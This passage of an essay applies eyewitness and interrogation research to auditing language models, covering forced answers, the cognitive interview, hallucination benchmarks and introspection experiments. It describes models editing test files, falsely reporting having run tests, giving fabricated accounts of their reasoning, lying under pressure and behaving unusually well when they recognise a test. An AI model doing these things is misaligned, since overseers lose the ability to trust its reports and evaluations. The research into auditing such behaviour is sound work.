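The first gains in accuracy reduce quantity less than later ones do. Going from 0 to 50% raises accuracy by 25 points and lowers quantity by 9, while going from 50 to 80% raises accuracy by 15 points and lowers quantity by about 16. Real participants showed a similar pattern. When a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, the option to skip raised accuracy by 19 percentage points and lowered quantity by only 3. When a single wrong answer forfeited all their winnings, accuracy rose by another 15 points, but quantity fell by 13. A quarter of the people in that group made no mistakes.

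Offering witnesses an "I don't know" option makes their accounts more accurate only if they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Otherwise, it just makes the accounts shorter. This ability is different from calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. Someone who is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no way to decide which answers to drop. Someone who is 41% sure of every right answer and 40% sure of every wrong one is poorly calibrated but could sort them perfectly.

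Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) point out that people can also make an answer more likely to be correct by making it vaguer. A witness who isn't sure that the man left at 7:40 can say that he left in the evening. If the interviewer then insists on an exact time, the free report becomes a forced one again.

### When people have to invent an answer

Forcing a witness to answer can also make later reports less accurate. Ackil and Zaragoza (1998), in *Memorial Consequences of Forced Confabulation*, showed children and college students part of a film and required some of them to answer every question, including questions about things that had not happened. A week later, people of all ages claimed to have seen some of the things they had made up, the children more often than the students. In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), Zaragoza and colleagues had the interviewer confirm some of the invented answers.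 This led to more false memories, held with more confidence, and made people more likely to volunteer the inventions one to two months later.

These are source-monitoring errors in which the witness supplied the false detail. An interviewer who never mentions a weapon can therefore still create a memory of one by refusing to accept "I don't know" when asking what the man was holding.

When a question forces a model to make up an answer, that answer also stays in the context and can influence later ones, but an auditor can remove it by starting a new context.

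### The order of questions in child interviews

In the 1990s, researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) developed a protocol for interviewing children who may have been abused. Its order of questions keeps the interviewer's information out of the child's account for as long as possible:

1. The interviewer explains the rules. The child should describe only what really happened, say "I don't know" instead of guessing, and correct the interviewer's mistakes.
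2. The child practises by describing a recent harmless event, such as a birthday, in as much detail as possible.
3. The interviewer raises the subject without naming it, for instance by asking why the child has come to talk.
4. The interviewer asks for everything that happened, from beginning to end, and then for more about things the child has mentioned.
5. Questions beginning with "who", "where" or "when" fill in missing details.
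6. Yes-or-no questions and questions with fixed options come last, followed by another open request.

In *A structured forensic interview protocol* (2007), Lamb, Orbach and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that interviewers who used the protocol asked at least three times as many open questions as they did without it, and about half as many suggestive and fixed-option questions. This is good evidence that the protocol changes how interviewers ask questions, but weaker evidence that it makes children's accounts more accurate, because investigators in real cases seldom know for certain what happened.

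The case that open questions produce more accurate accounts therefore depends largely on experiments, and not all of them favour open questions. In Memon and Vartoukian's classroom study, children's first answers to closed questions were more accurate than their first answers to open ones, although a child who guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time. Closed questions are most clearly harmful when they are also misleading and the child is vulnerable. *Children's suggestibility research* (Hritz, Royer and colleagues, 2015) reports that children with intellectual disabilities make more errors than other children on closed misleading questions. Studies often find no difference between the two groups when the misleading question is open.

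An open question also can't prevent errors that come from the witness's own expectations. Hritz and colleagues describe an experiment in which children recalled a visit to a doctor who had left out some usual procedures, such as listening to the heart with a stethoscope. Six-year-olds were more likely than four-year-olds to report procedures that had not happened, presumably because they knew more about what doctors do. Language models have learned a lot about how people repair programs. A model asked to describe everything it did may well report running the tests at the end when it didn't, because that is what usually happens, even if no question suggested it.

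### How often models guess

A model can also decline to answer, and evaluators now measure how often it does. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models, asks them 3,000 open questions in a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts two things separately, much as Koriat and Goldsmith did. One is the share of all questions the model gets right, which the company calls accuracy but Koriat and Goldsmith would call quantity. The other is the "hallucination rate", defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as

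hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. In autumn 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, had rates of 55% and 59% at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

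A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. To judge how far to trust its answers, we also need to know how many it gets right. We can work this out for two models using the benchmark's net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46 and got 68% of the questions right. The rest of the table is calculated from those figures, with rounding.

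| | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, but a larger share of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers were correct. An auditor who has to rely on individual answers should therefore prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, though a student looking for a lead might prefer Claude Fable 5.1.

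A model's tendency to guess can change much more than its knowledge. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while the share of right answers rose only modestly. If GPT-6 Astra had simply become less likely to answer any question, it would have withheld right answers as well. Unless new knowledge made up for those losses, it must have some ability to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, which is the ability that free report depends on in people.

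These are general-knowledge questions, and the results may not predict how readily a model will answer "I don't know" when asked why it edited a file. The effect of incentives is easier to carry over. Koriat and Goldsmith's participants raised their threshold for answering when mistakes were penalized more heavily. A test that gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" makes guessing the best policy, and training on such tests could teach a model to guess.

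### Forced choices and open answers in models

Many tests of models still require a choice from a list. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined how this affects measurements of political opinion. Most earlier researchers who gave models a popular political questionnaire had forced them to pick one of its options. When Röttger and colleagues dropped that requirement, the models gave substantively different answers, and the answers changed again when the models could respond at length. Answers also varied with how the prompt forced a choice. These models are now old, but the problem lies partly in the format, because a forced choice can make a model with no settled opinion appear to have one.

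A forced-choice format can also hide a refusal. In Parikh's experiment, a one-word "no" may only have meant that the model declined to choose.

Forced choices are still useful alongside open questions. Suppose an auditor asks a model which of four files it changed first and allows the answer "I can't tell". If the model often declines, the auditor can ask again in fresh contexts without that option. Forced answers that are right about a quarter of the time suggest that the model couldn't tell. If they are right 80% of the time, the model had the information and its threshold for reporting was too high. Forcing a witness to choose in this way would risk creating a false memory.

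### The cognitive interview

Free report improves accuracy because witnesses leave out doubtful details, so it cannot give an investigator anything new. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher began developing the cognitive interview to help cooperative witnesses remember more. It combines open recall with memory aids.

The cognitive interview draws on two ideas about memory. The first is Endel Tulving's principle of encoding specificity, which holds that a cue brings back a memory to the extent that it matches what was present when the memory formed. The second is that the memory of an event has many features, so if one cue doesn't bring back a detail, another may. Geiselman, Fisher and colleagues began with four memory aids and later added advice on how to run the conversation, including the advice in the first and last rows of the table.

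| Part | What the interviewer does | Why it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport | Puts the witness at ease and makes clear that the witness will do most of the talking | Anxiety and distraction interrupt the search, and a passive witness waits for questions |
| Context reinstatement | Asks the witness to picture the place and recall their thoughts and feelings | More cues match those present during the event |
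| Report everything | Asks for every detail, however minor or incomplete | Witnesses don't know what matters, and one detail can bring back another |
| Changed order | Asks for the events backwards, or from the middle | A new starting point offers new cues, and the witness relies less on how such events usually go |
| Changed perspective | Asks what someone else there would have seen | A different viewpoint may reach different details |
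| Witness-compatible questioning | Asks about each thing while the witness is picturing it, instead of following a checklist | The relevant cues are already active, and jumping between topics breaks concentration |

In the first trial, in 1984, participants who used the memory aids recalled more correct details than those who only filled in a questionnaire. In a more realistic trial in 1985, people watched police training films of violent crimes, and experienced law-enforcement officers interviewed them two days later. The cognitive interview produced an average of 41.2 correct details and 7.3 errors, compared with 29.4 and 6.1 in a standard interview. It produced 40% more correct information at almost the same accuracy (85% compared with 83%). Hypnosis, which some police forces used at the time, produced 38.0 correct details and 5.9 errors. The revised version of the cognitive interview,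 tested in 1987, produced 45% more correct information than the original.

Fisher, Geiselman and Amador (1989) trained detectives in Miami to use the cognitive interview and compared how they interviewed real victims and witnesses before and after the training. The trained detectives obtained 47% more information than before, and 63% more than untrained colleagues. Because the cases were real, the researchers could check only some of this information.

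Later reviews support the early results. *The Cognitive Interview: A Meta-analysis* (Köhnken, Milne and colleagues, 1999) combined 55 comparisons involving nearly 2,500 people. The cognitive interview increased correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and errors by 0.28. Accuracy was 85% in cognitive interviews and 82% in the comparison interviews. *The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010), a review of 25 years of research, also found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors.

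The cognitive interview produces more information of about the same quality, so its memory aids probably help people remember more and not just say more. The instruction to report everything, on its own, might lower the witness's threshold and add details at the expense of accuracy. Koriat and Goldsmith cite experiments in which people told to be less inhibited reported more items, most of them wrong. Part of the gain in information may come from the extra time, since cognitive interviews usually take longer.

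The cognitive interview has limits even with people. Witnesses who have just had one can be worse at recognising a face, though a delay of half an hour seems to prevent this. Verkampt and Ginet (2010) found that children remained less suggestible when the interviewer left out the request to change the order of events, so one part of the method may work against its overall purpose.

### Interview methods as prompts

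Zhu and Yang drew on the cognitive interview and several other police methods for their test, described earlier, of whether a model was trained on information about a person. They give the model a name and a list of related names and terms as clues, then ask who or what the name refers to. For a real person, the clues are the first 20 names and terms in that person's Wikipedia article.

Each of the five strategies varies the prompt differently. A small program converts every reply into numbers that represent its meaning, measures how similar the replies are, and predicts whether the name was in the training data. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) for OpenLLaMA-7B, an open model with a public training corpus. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real name scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

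| Strategy | What changes between prompts | AUC, people | AUC, organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Order of the clues | 0.970 | 0.877 |
| Multiangle | Which clues appear | 0.969 | 0.892 |
| Multirole | Nothing but the temperature | 0.965 | 0.889 |
| Misleading | One clue is false | 0.943 | 0.801 |
| Gradual | Number of clues | 0.885 | 0.826 |
| Best earlier method | | 0.800 | 0.708 |

All five strategies beat the earlier methods, which were designed to detect particular texts rather than knowledge about a person. But a high AUC doesn't make a test safe for accusing a developer of using someone's data. When Zhu and Yang allowed only 1% of invented people to be misclassified as real, the repeated strategy, which had the highest AUC, detected no more than 31% of real people, while the multiangle strategy detected up to 73%.

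Zhu and Yang trace the repeated strategy to the cognitive interview's changed order and the multiangle strategy to its changed perspective. If these techniques worked for the reasons they work in people, they should do better than asking the same question over and over, but in this model they barely did. The multirole strategy keeps the prompt the same and changes only how much chance affects the answer. Its AUC for people was within 0.005 of the best, and for organisations it did slightly better than shuffling the clues.

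The scoring also supports this. The program measures only how similar the model's replies are. It does not check whether the statements about a person are true, although a cognitive interview is meant to obtain more correct details. Simply averaging the similarities, with no further training, gave an AUC of 0.967 for the repeated strategy, so nearly all of its success came from consistency.

Varying the prompt helped more in a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, where shuffling the clues gave an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.878 for changing the temperature. Perhaps a larger model repeats itself on an identical prompt even when it is guessing, so that only a changed prompt reveals the guess. That would be a good reason to vary questions, but nothing to do with retrieving a memory. Qwen's developers have not published its training data, so Zhu and Yang could not confirm which real names it had seen.

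The results for the two weakest strategies are hard to interpret. Zhu and Yang scored the gradual strategy differently from the other four, comparing each reply only with the one before it, and they think this explains part of the gap. The misleading strategy gives the model a false clue, which can make its answers inconsistent even when it has information about the person. Zhu and Yang suggest that models are more easily misled about organisations because the training data on them is more scattered. Similarly, people accept false details more readily when their memory is weak.

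A more basic problem with the design is that the clues for a real person all came from one article, while the clues for each invented person came from 20 unrelated pages. Suppose the clues for a real name are a cricket ground, two county clubs and a tour of Australia. A model that had never seen the name could still consistently answer that the person was a cricketer. For an invented name, with clues about a Polish village, a jazz label and a species of beetle, its answers would vary. Some of the AUC may therefore come from recognising whether the clues belong together. Qwen sometimes described the clues for an invented name as a random assortment.

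Accuracy rose as Zhu and Yang added clues, up to about 20 clues for people. They interpret this as the clues activating the model's memory, much as context reinstatement is supposed to do for a witness. But more clues from one article also make their common theme more obvious. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could take all the clues for an invented cricketer from the article on a real one. If the method still distinguished invented people from real ones, it would be detecting the model's knowledge of the person.

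### Which parts work on a model

Context reinstatement has the closest counterpart, and independent evidence supports it. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This resembles encoding specificity, because the cue works best when it matches the form in which the model learned the fact. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has learned a fact should therefore ask about it from several directions before concluding that the model doesn't know it.

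A model has much less to retrieve when the events are in its context. Berglund and colleagues found that models could easily reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt. If the log of a task has dropped out of a long conversation, the auditor can put it back, which helps far more than asking a witness to picture the scene. Doing so also changes the value of the answer, since the model is now reading a record that the auditor could read too.

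Models often summarise, and a summary such as "fixed the bug and confirmed that it works" may leave out an edit to the test files. Asking for everything the model did, in order, produces specific claims to compare with the log. It also gives the model more opportunities to invent plausible steps, so the method is much less useful without a log. Nobody seems to have measured whether accuracy holds up in models as it does in people, so there is no reason to expect that it will.

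Changing the order of recall should help less with a model than with a human witness. A model asked to list its actions backwards still has the same text in its context, so the new order shouldn't make anything easier to retrieve. It can still expose inconsistencies in the model's account, and Zhu and Yang's results suggest that consistency is informative. Other ways of varying the question might work just as well.

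Changing perspective is the part of the cognitive interview to avoid with language models. A witness asked what the cashier saw may remember something new but may also speculate, and a language model will readily write an account from anyone's point of view. If an auditor asks what another programmer watching the task would have noticed, the answer may be convincing fiction. The multiangle strategy isn't evidence in favor of changing perspective, because it changes the clues and never asks the model to take someone else's viewpoint.

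Building rapport with a model resembles building rapport with a witness mostly in name. Models show no sign of searching their context more thoroughly after a friendly introduction, and rapport may do harm, since emotional appeals and requests for reassurance made several models in earlier experiments more likely to agree. The ground rules that accompany rapport-building are more useful. An auditor can tell a model in neutral language that the question may contain mistakes and that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. These instructions may also make a model too ready to decline, so the auditor should try the questions with and without them.

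Witness-compatible questioning was designed to preserve concentration, but it also protects a model against suggestion. If the model says that it "updated several files", the auditor can ask which files, without mentioning tests. The NICHD protocol uses the child's own words for the same purpose. Someone interviewing a child must save the closed questions for the end, because they can affect everything that follows. The auditor can instead copy the conversation where the open account ends and put each closed question to a separate copy. "Did you edit the test files?" then can't influence the answer to "Did you delete anything?", and neither question can alter the account the model has already given.

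## Whether a model can observe what it is asked to report

A witness to a crash was there when it happened, but it is less clear whether a model observed, in any useful sense, its own decision to edit the test files. The decision took place in the network's activations, the numbers it computes for each token, and most of the information in them never reaches the text. The model will still give a fluent answer to "Why did you edit the test files?", and that answer could come from at least four sources.

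| Origin of the answer | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own transcript | It infers from its earlier messages that the tests kept failing | See whether another model infers the same from the same text |
| Training text about people and AI | It gives the reason a programmer would usually give | Ask the same question about AI systems in general |
| Answers taught in later training | It repeats a standard reply about its motives or feelings | Compare versions from before and after that training |
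| Causal access | Part of the computation behind the edit also affects the report | Change that computation and see whether the report changes |

Of the four, only causal access resembles observation, though any of them can produce an accurate answer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature setting. Later work found that the model's answer, which had looked like access to something hidden, followed the style of the sentence and not the actual setting. A different model could infer the temperature just as well from the same text.

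### Explanations of choices people didn't make

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* reports that they preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, and that nobody gave position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices with general beliefs about why anyone would like a thing. If so, an onlooker with the same beliefs should be able to explain a choice about as well as the person who made it.

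The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical readings misidentify what we should expect introspection to reveal. The position effect is a difference in how often shoppers, taken as a group, chose each position. A shopper who said that the last pair felt softest may have described her experience correctly and been wrong only about its cause.

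*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which the researchers could know that a participant's explanation was wrong. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and chose the one they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it. People often failed to notice and gave reasons anyway, an effect called choice blindness. According to *The Psychologist*, the reasons people gave after a swap were as detailed and confident as those they gave for their real choices, and later interviews suggested that they hadn't just been too polite to object.

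*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that in a version with jam and tea, shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than half. When shoppers missed a swap, the reasons they gave can't have caused their choice, because they had chosen the other product. Explanations of real choices may still be accurate, but a listener can't tell from the explanation whether it was invented.

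### How a model says it adds

Language models offer a more direct test, because researchers can partly trace a model's computation and compare it with the model's explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

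Anthropic's account is that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but developed its own method for adding "in its head" because no text showed it how. The stocking shoppers may also have drawn on other people's explanations when they gave the usual reasons for liking stockings.

In the same project, the researchers asked the model for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily compute, and told it that they had got 4. The step after the cosine was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. An auditor who asked "Did my hint change your answer?" and relied on the written working would be misled.

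These are case studies of one old model, and Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. The addition example also required a one-word answer. A model that writes out its working before it answers may carry the 1 in the text, and can then describe its method by reading what it wrote. When tracing isn't possible, an auditor can still test a stated reason by removing it. If a model says it edited the test files because they were out of date, the auditor can update the files, run the task again and see whether the edits stop.

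### Planting a concept

The addition example shows that a model can explain itself without access, but not that it never has any. To look for access, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed a model's activations in a known way and tested whether its reports changed to match. The procedure, called concept injection, works like this:

1. Record the model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents bread.
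2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and that some trials are controls, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern to the activations while the model answers, or add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the model reports a thought before it has written the word, and then names the concept correctly.

The last rule stops the model from working out the answer by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's 2025 models, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

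Lindsey also checked whether the injected patterns simply make a model say "yes", and found that they did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no". So in these trials the report depended on the internal state, a link that an ordinary interview cannot establish.

Most attempts still failed. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had affected its words even though it reported no effect. Even a successful report can combine what the model observed with details it made up. Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", for example, but nobody could check that description. The experiment verified only that the model had noticed something and named it correctly.

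The wording of the question mattered too. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials with no injection and 42% of trials with one. It showed signs of recognising the injected concept in only 2 of the 50 injected trials. An interviewer who asks a question this vague can expect many false alarms.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. In Lindsey's example, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident, whereas many of Johansson and colleagues' participants defended choices they had not made. But when Lindsey also added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own and explained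 why it had said it. The model apparently used its earlier activations to judge what it had intended, so Lindsey could make it report an intention it had not had by changing them.

### Noticing a thought or noticing that something is odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass the detection test by noticing only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. Two open models that had passed the original test, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, often reported an injected thought on these trials too.

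Those trials offered no correct option, since the model could choose only between an injected thought and nothing. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with "manipulation of the text" as a third option. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers could not test Lindsey's Claude models, whose activations are not available outside Anthropic. They conclude that detecting an injection isn't enough to prove that models have access to their internal states, but not that models lack it. General sensitivity to oddness would not explain how Opus 4.1 named the right concept. However, a strong enough injected pattern for bread may make the model likely to say "bread" without any self-observation.

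In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show how little it may take to locate a disturbance in a model's activations. They gave an open model, OLMo 3 32B, nine short numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of pretraining, the classifier reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even before any training, when the weights were random, the activations carried enough of a trace for the classifier to be right 37.2% of the time.

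A large disturbance, then, has an obvious effect that a model can learn to report without any general ability to inspect its reasoning. The early result also shows that a network can contain information it can't yet report. Rubin and colleagues used a disturbance four times the size of a typical activation and introduced it at the first layer. When they introduced it a few layers later at the same strength, the finished model found the right sentence only 37.7% of the time.

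Whether a model says "yes" depends heavily on its training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the detection test to versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The table shows how often each version reported an injected thought.

| Version of the model | With an injection | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
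| After post-training, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The pretrained version often answered "yes" but could not tell the trials apart. In OLMo, the ability to tell them apart appeared only with training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Macar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in Gemma, where some components respond to a disturbance by suppressing others that produce "no" by default.

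Macar and colleagues suppressed refusals by removing an activation pattern that makes the model decline requests. They suspect that teaching models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts, and that these denials hide true detections. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the model would have some information but a high threshold for reporting it. Rubin and colleagues' forced-choice test involves no such threshold, which may be why a pretrained model could pass it.

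Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms. The version with refusals suppressed falsely reports an injection in 7.3% of trials without one. Its "yes" is right about 90% of the time if half of all trials contain an injection, but only about 8% of the time if one in a hundred does.

A model's "no" is also weak evidence. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% when the question was simple. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier activations, the probability after an injection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by 0.6 percentage points. The small rise in false alarms indicates that the explanation mostly helped the model use information it already had, rather than acting as a leading question.

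### Predicting its own habits

A model asked about its dispositions can only predict its own behaviour, but training can sometimes make those predictions accurate. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. The models did this better than other models trained on the same records of those answers, which suggests that they used information the records didn't contain. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in 21 open models without this training. They compared what the models said about grammar with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences.

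Models can also describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, even if the training examples only demonstrated the habit. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small addition to the weights was enough to produce this ability, and that adding a single pattern to the activations reproduced the whole effect. If training on risky bets strengthens a general pattern for risk, that pattern could make the model both choose risky bets and call itself bold. The description would then depend on the disposition, as a grounded report should, without the model having examined anything.

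*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looked for an internal sign that a model's description of itself is faithful. Its models learned preferences from a decision task and, with enough training, began to report them accurately, although nobody had trained them to do so. In models that reported accurately, the parts of the network that contributed to the decision overlapped more with the parts that contributed to the report. Measuring this overlap may eventually help auditors, but so far the finding applies to one artificial setting.

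In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the broadest test of whether a model's ordinary self-descriptions are about that model. Across nine evaluations, they measured how often twelve models did things like give up a correct answer under pushback or lie under pressure. They then collected predictions of those rates from several sources. The correlation in the table shows how well each source predicted which situations would produce more of the behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

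| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
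| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Nisbett and Wilson's account would predict this result for people, with other models here taking the place of onlookers. Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI in general, and the best prediction came without asking the model at all. The word "you" did clearly lower the predicted rate of harmful behaviours, by an average of 15 percentage points compared with the same question about a generic agent.

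Blandfort and Pawar's results need not contradict Binder and colleagues'. A model can predict its answer to one prompt by running much of the computation that would produce it, but its rate of rule-breaking across hundreds of situations is not the result of any single computation. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved the models' predictions of the recorded behaviour but also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before the training. If the leading models recognised the tests as tests and behaved unusually well, the measured rates would be a poor standard for judging their predictions.

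### Interviews about experience and welfare

Some developers and outside groups also ask models whether they have experiences, what they prefer and whether anything distresses them, since a model that could suffer might deserve moral consideration. Nobody has ground truth for the answers about experience. Researchers know when they have injected the concept of bread into a model, but they don't know how to inject or measure an experience.

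Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare, interviewed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A published summary of the assessment, *Eleos AI Research*, lists as a key finding that the model was significantly less suggestible on welfare topics than the older Claude Opus 4. Mythos Preview readily described itself as if it had experiences but usually qualified this, for example by saying that something "functions like" a sensation. Anthropic later revised its account of the Eleos findings in the model's system card, its published safety report, to match the latest version of the assessment.

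Lower suggestibility is an improvement, but Eleos also found that the model's stated task preferences, though largely consistent, only weakly predicted what it did. If consistent answers are poor evidence about task preferences, there is little reason to trust them more about experience, which can't be checked this way.

Training could also explain why a model's answers are consistent. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that another Claude model answered welfare questions as if someone had trained it how to answer, though he does not know exactly what happened. In an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, Robert Long of Eleos calls self-reports noisy and easy to manipulate, but a good starting point for some purposes.

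Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, tried to check models' answers by looking inside the models. They put about 50 questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", to open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They also asked the same questions about humans and about language models in general, and used negated versions. The models said that humans are sentient and that they themselves are not.

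To find out whether the denials were honest, Kaiser and Enderby trained classifiers to read a model's belief from its activations. They used questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises, and sometimes instructed the model to say "yes" or "no" to everything. This taught the classifiers to distinguish the model's belief from the answer it was about to give. The best type of classifier was almost perfectly accurate on new questions of this kind. On the sentience questions, the classifiers gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful.

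Kaiser and Enderby treat the combined result as evidence against sentience in these models, but it is at most evidence of their honesty. A model that had learned from its training that language models are not conscious would sincerely deny being conscious, whether or not the denial was true. Within the Qwen family, larger models denied sentience more confidently, which could mean better self-knowledge or just better learning of the standard answer.

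Berg and colleagues, in earlier work described by Kaiser and Enderby, found conflicting evidence. When they suppressed activation patterns associated with deception and role-play in a Llama model, it claimed consciousness more often. The model's usual denial might be a performance, or the suppressed patterns might affect how it talks about itself in other ways. Neither experiment can show which explanation is correct.

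### Stable answers and accurate ones

Researchers check whether a model's answer changes when they alter the question, to test suggestibility, or the model's internal state, to test its access to that state. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

| | Answer depends on the internal state | Answer doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer changes with the question** | Some access, but the wording distorts it | The interviewer supplies the answer |
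| **Answer stays the same** | Reliable access | A fixed answer, perhaps from training |

Low suggestibility puts a model in the bottom row but doesn't say which column it belongs in. Suppose a developer trains a model to reply that it is uncertain whether it has feelings. It may give that reply to friendly and hostile interviewers alike, whatever is going on inside it. One way to measure access is

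sensitivity = P(report, given the state) − P(report, given no such state)

In concept injection, the sensitivity is about 20 percentage points for Opus 4.1 at its best setting. It is about zero for the pretrained version of Gemma, which reported a thought about as often with an injection as without one, and exactly zero for a model that always answers "no". Repeating the question or adding pressure can't reveal sensitivity, because neither changes the state being asked about. Nobody can calculate sensitivity for questions about experience, because nobody knows in which trials the experience is present.

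Comparing a model's answers from before and after post-training gives only limited evidence of whether it can observe what it reports. If a denial of feelings appears only afterwards, developers may have taught it directly. But Macar and colleagues found that post-training also gave models the ability to detect injections, so an answer that first appears after training could still reflect something the model observes. A model with access to a state that training didn't change would also give the same answer before and after.

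According to Kaiser and Enderby, Perez and Long proposed in 2023 to get round this by training models on questions about themselves that have checkable answers, in the hope that accurate self-report would carry over to questions whose answers can't be checked. Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning experiments are discouraging, because the gains did not carry over broadly even from one measurable behaviour to another.

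## Asking a model about its own misconduct

Eyewitness methods are designed for witnesses who may be wrong but are trying to help. A suspect may have a reason to lie, and so may a model when an auditor asks whether it broke the rules. An interviewer can miss a guilty suspect or get a confession from an innocent one, and tactics that reduce the first error often increase the second.

### Interviewing a suspect

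Accusatory interrogation, the traditional method in the United States, begins once the interrogator has decided that the suspect is guilty. The interrogator states the accusation as fact, cuts off denials and offers excuses that make the offence seem less serious, a tactic called minimisation. American police may also lie about the evidence. Nearly every question presupposes guilt, as "Why did you edit the test files?" does when put to a model.

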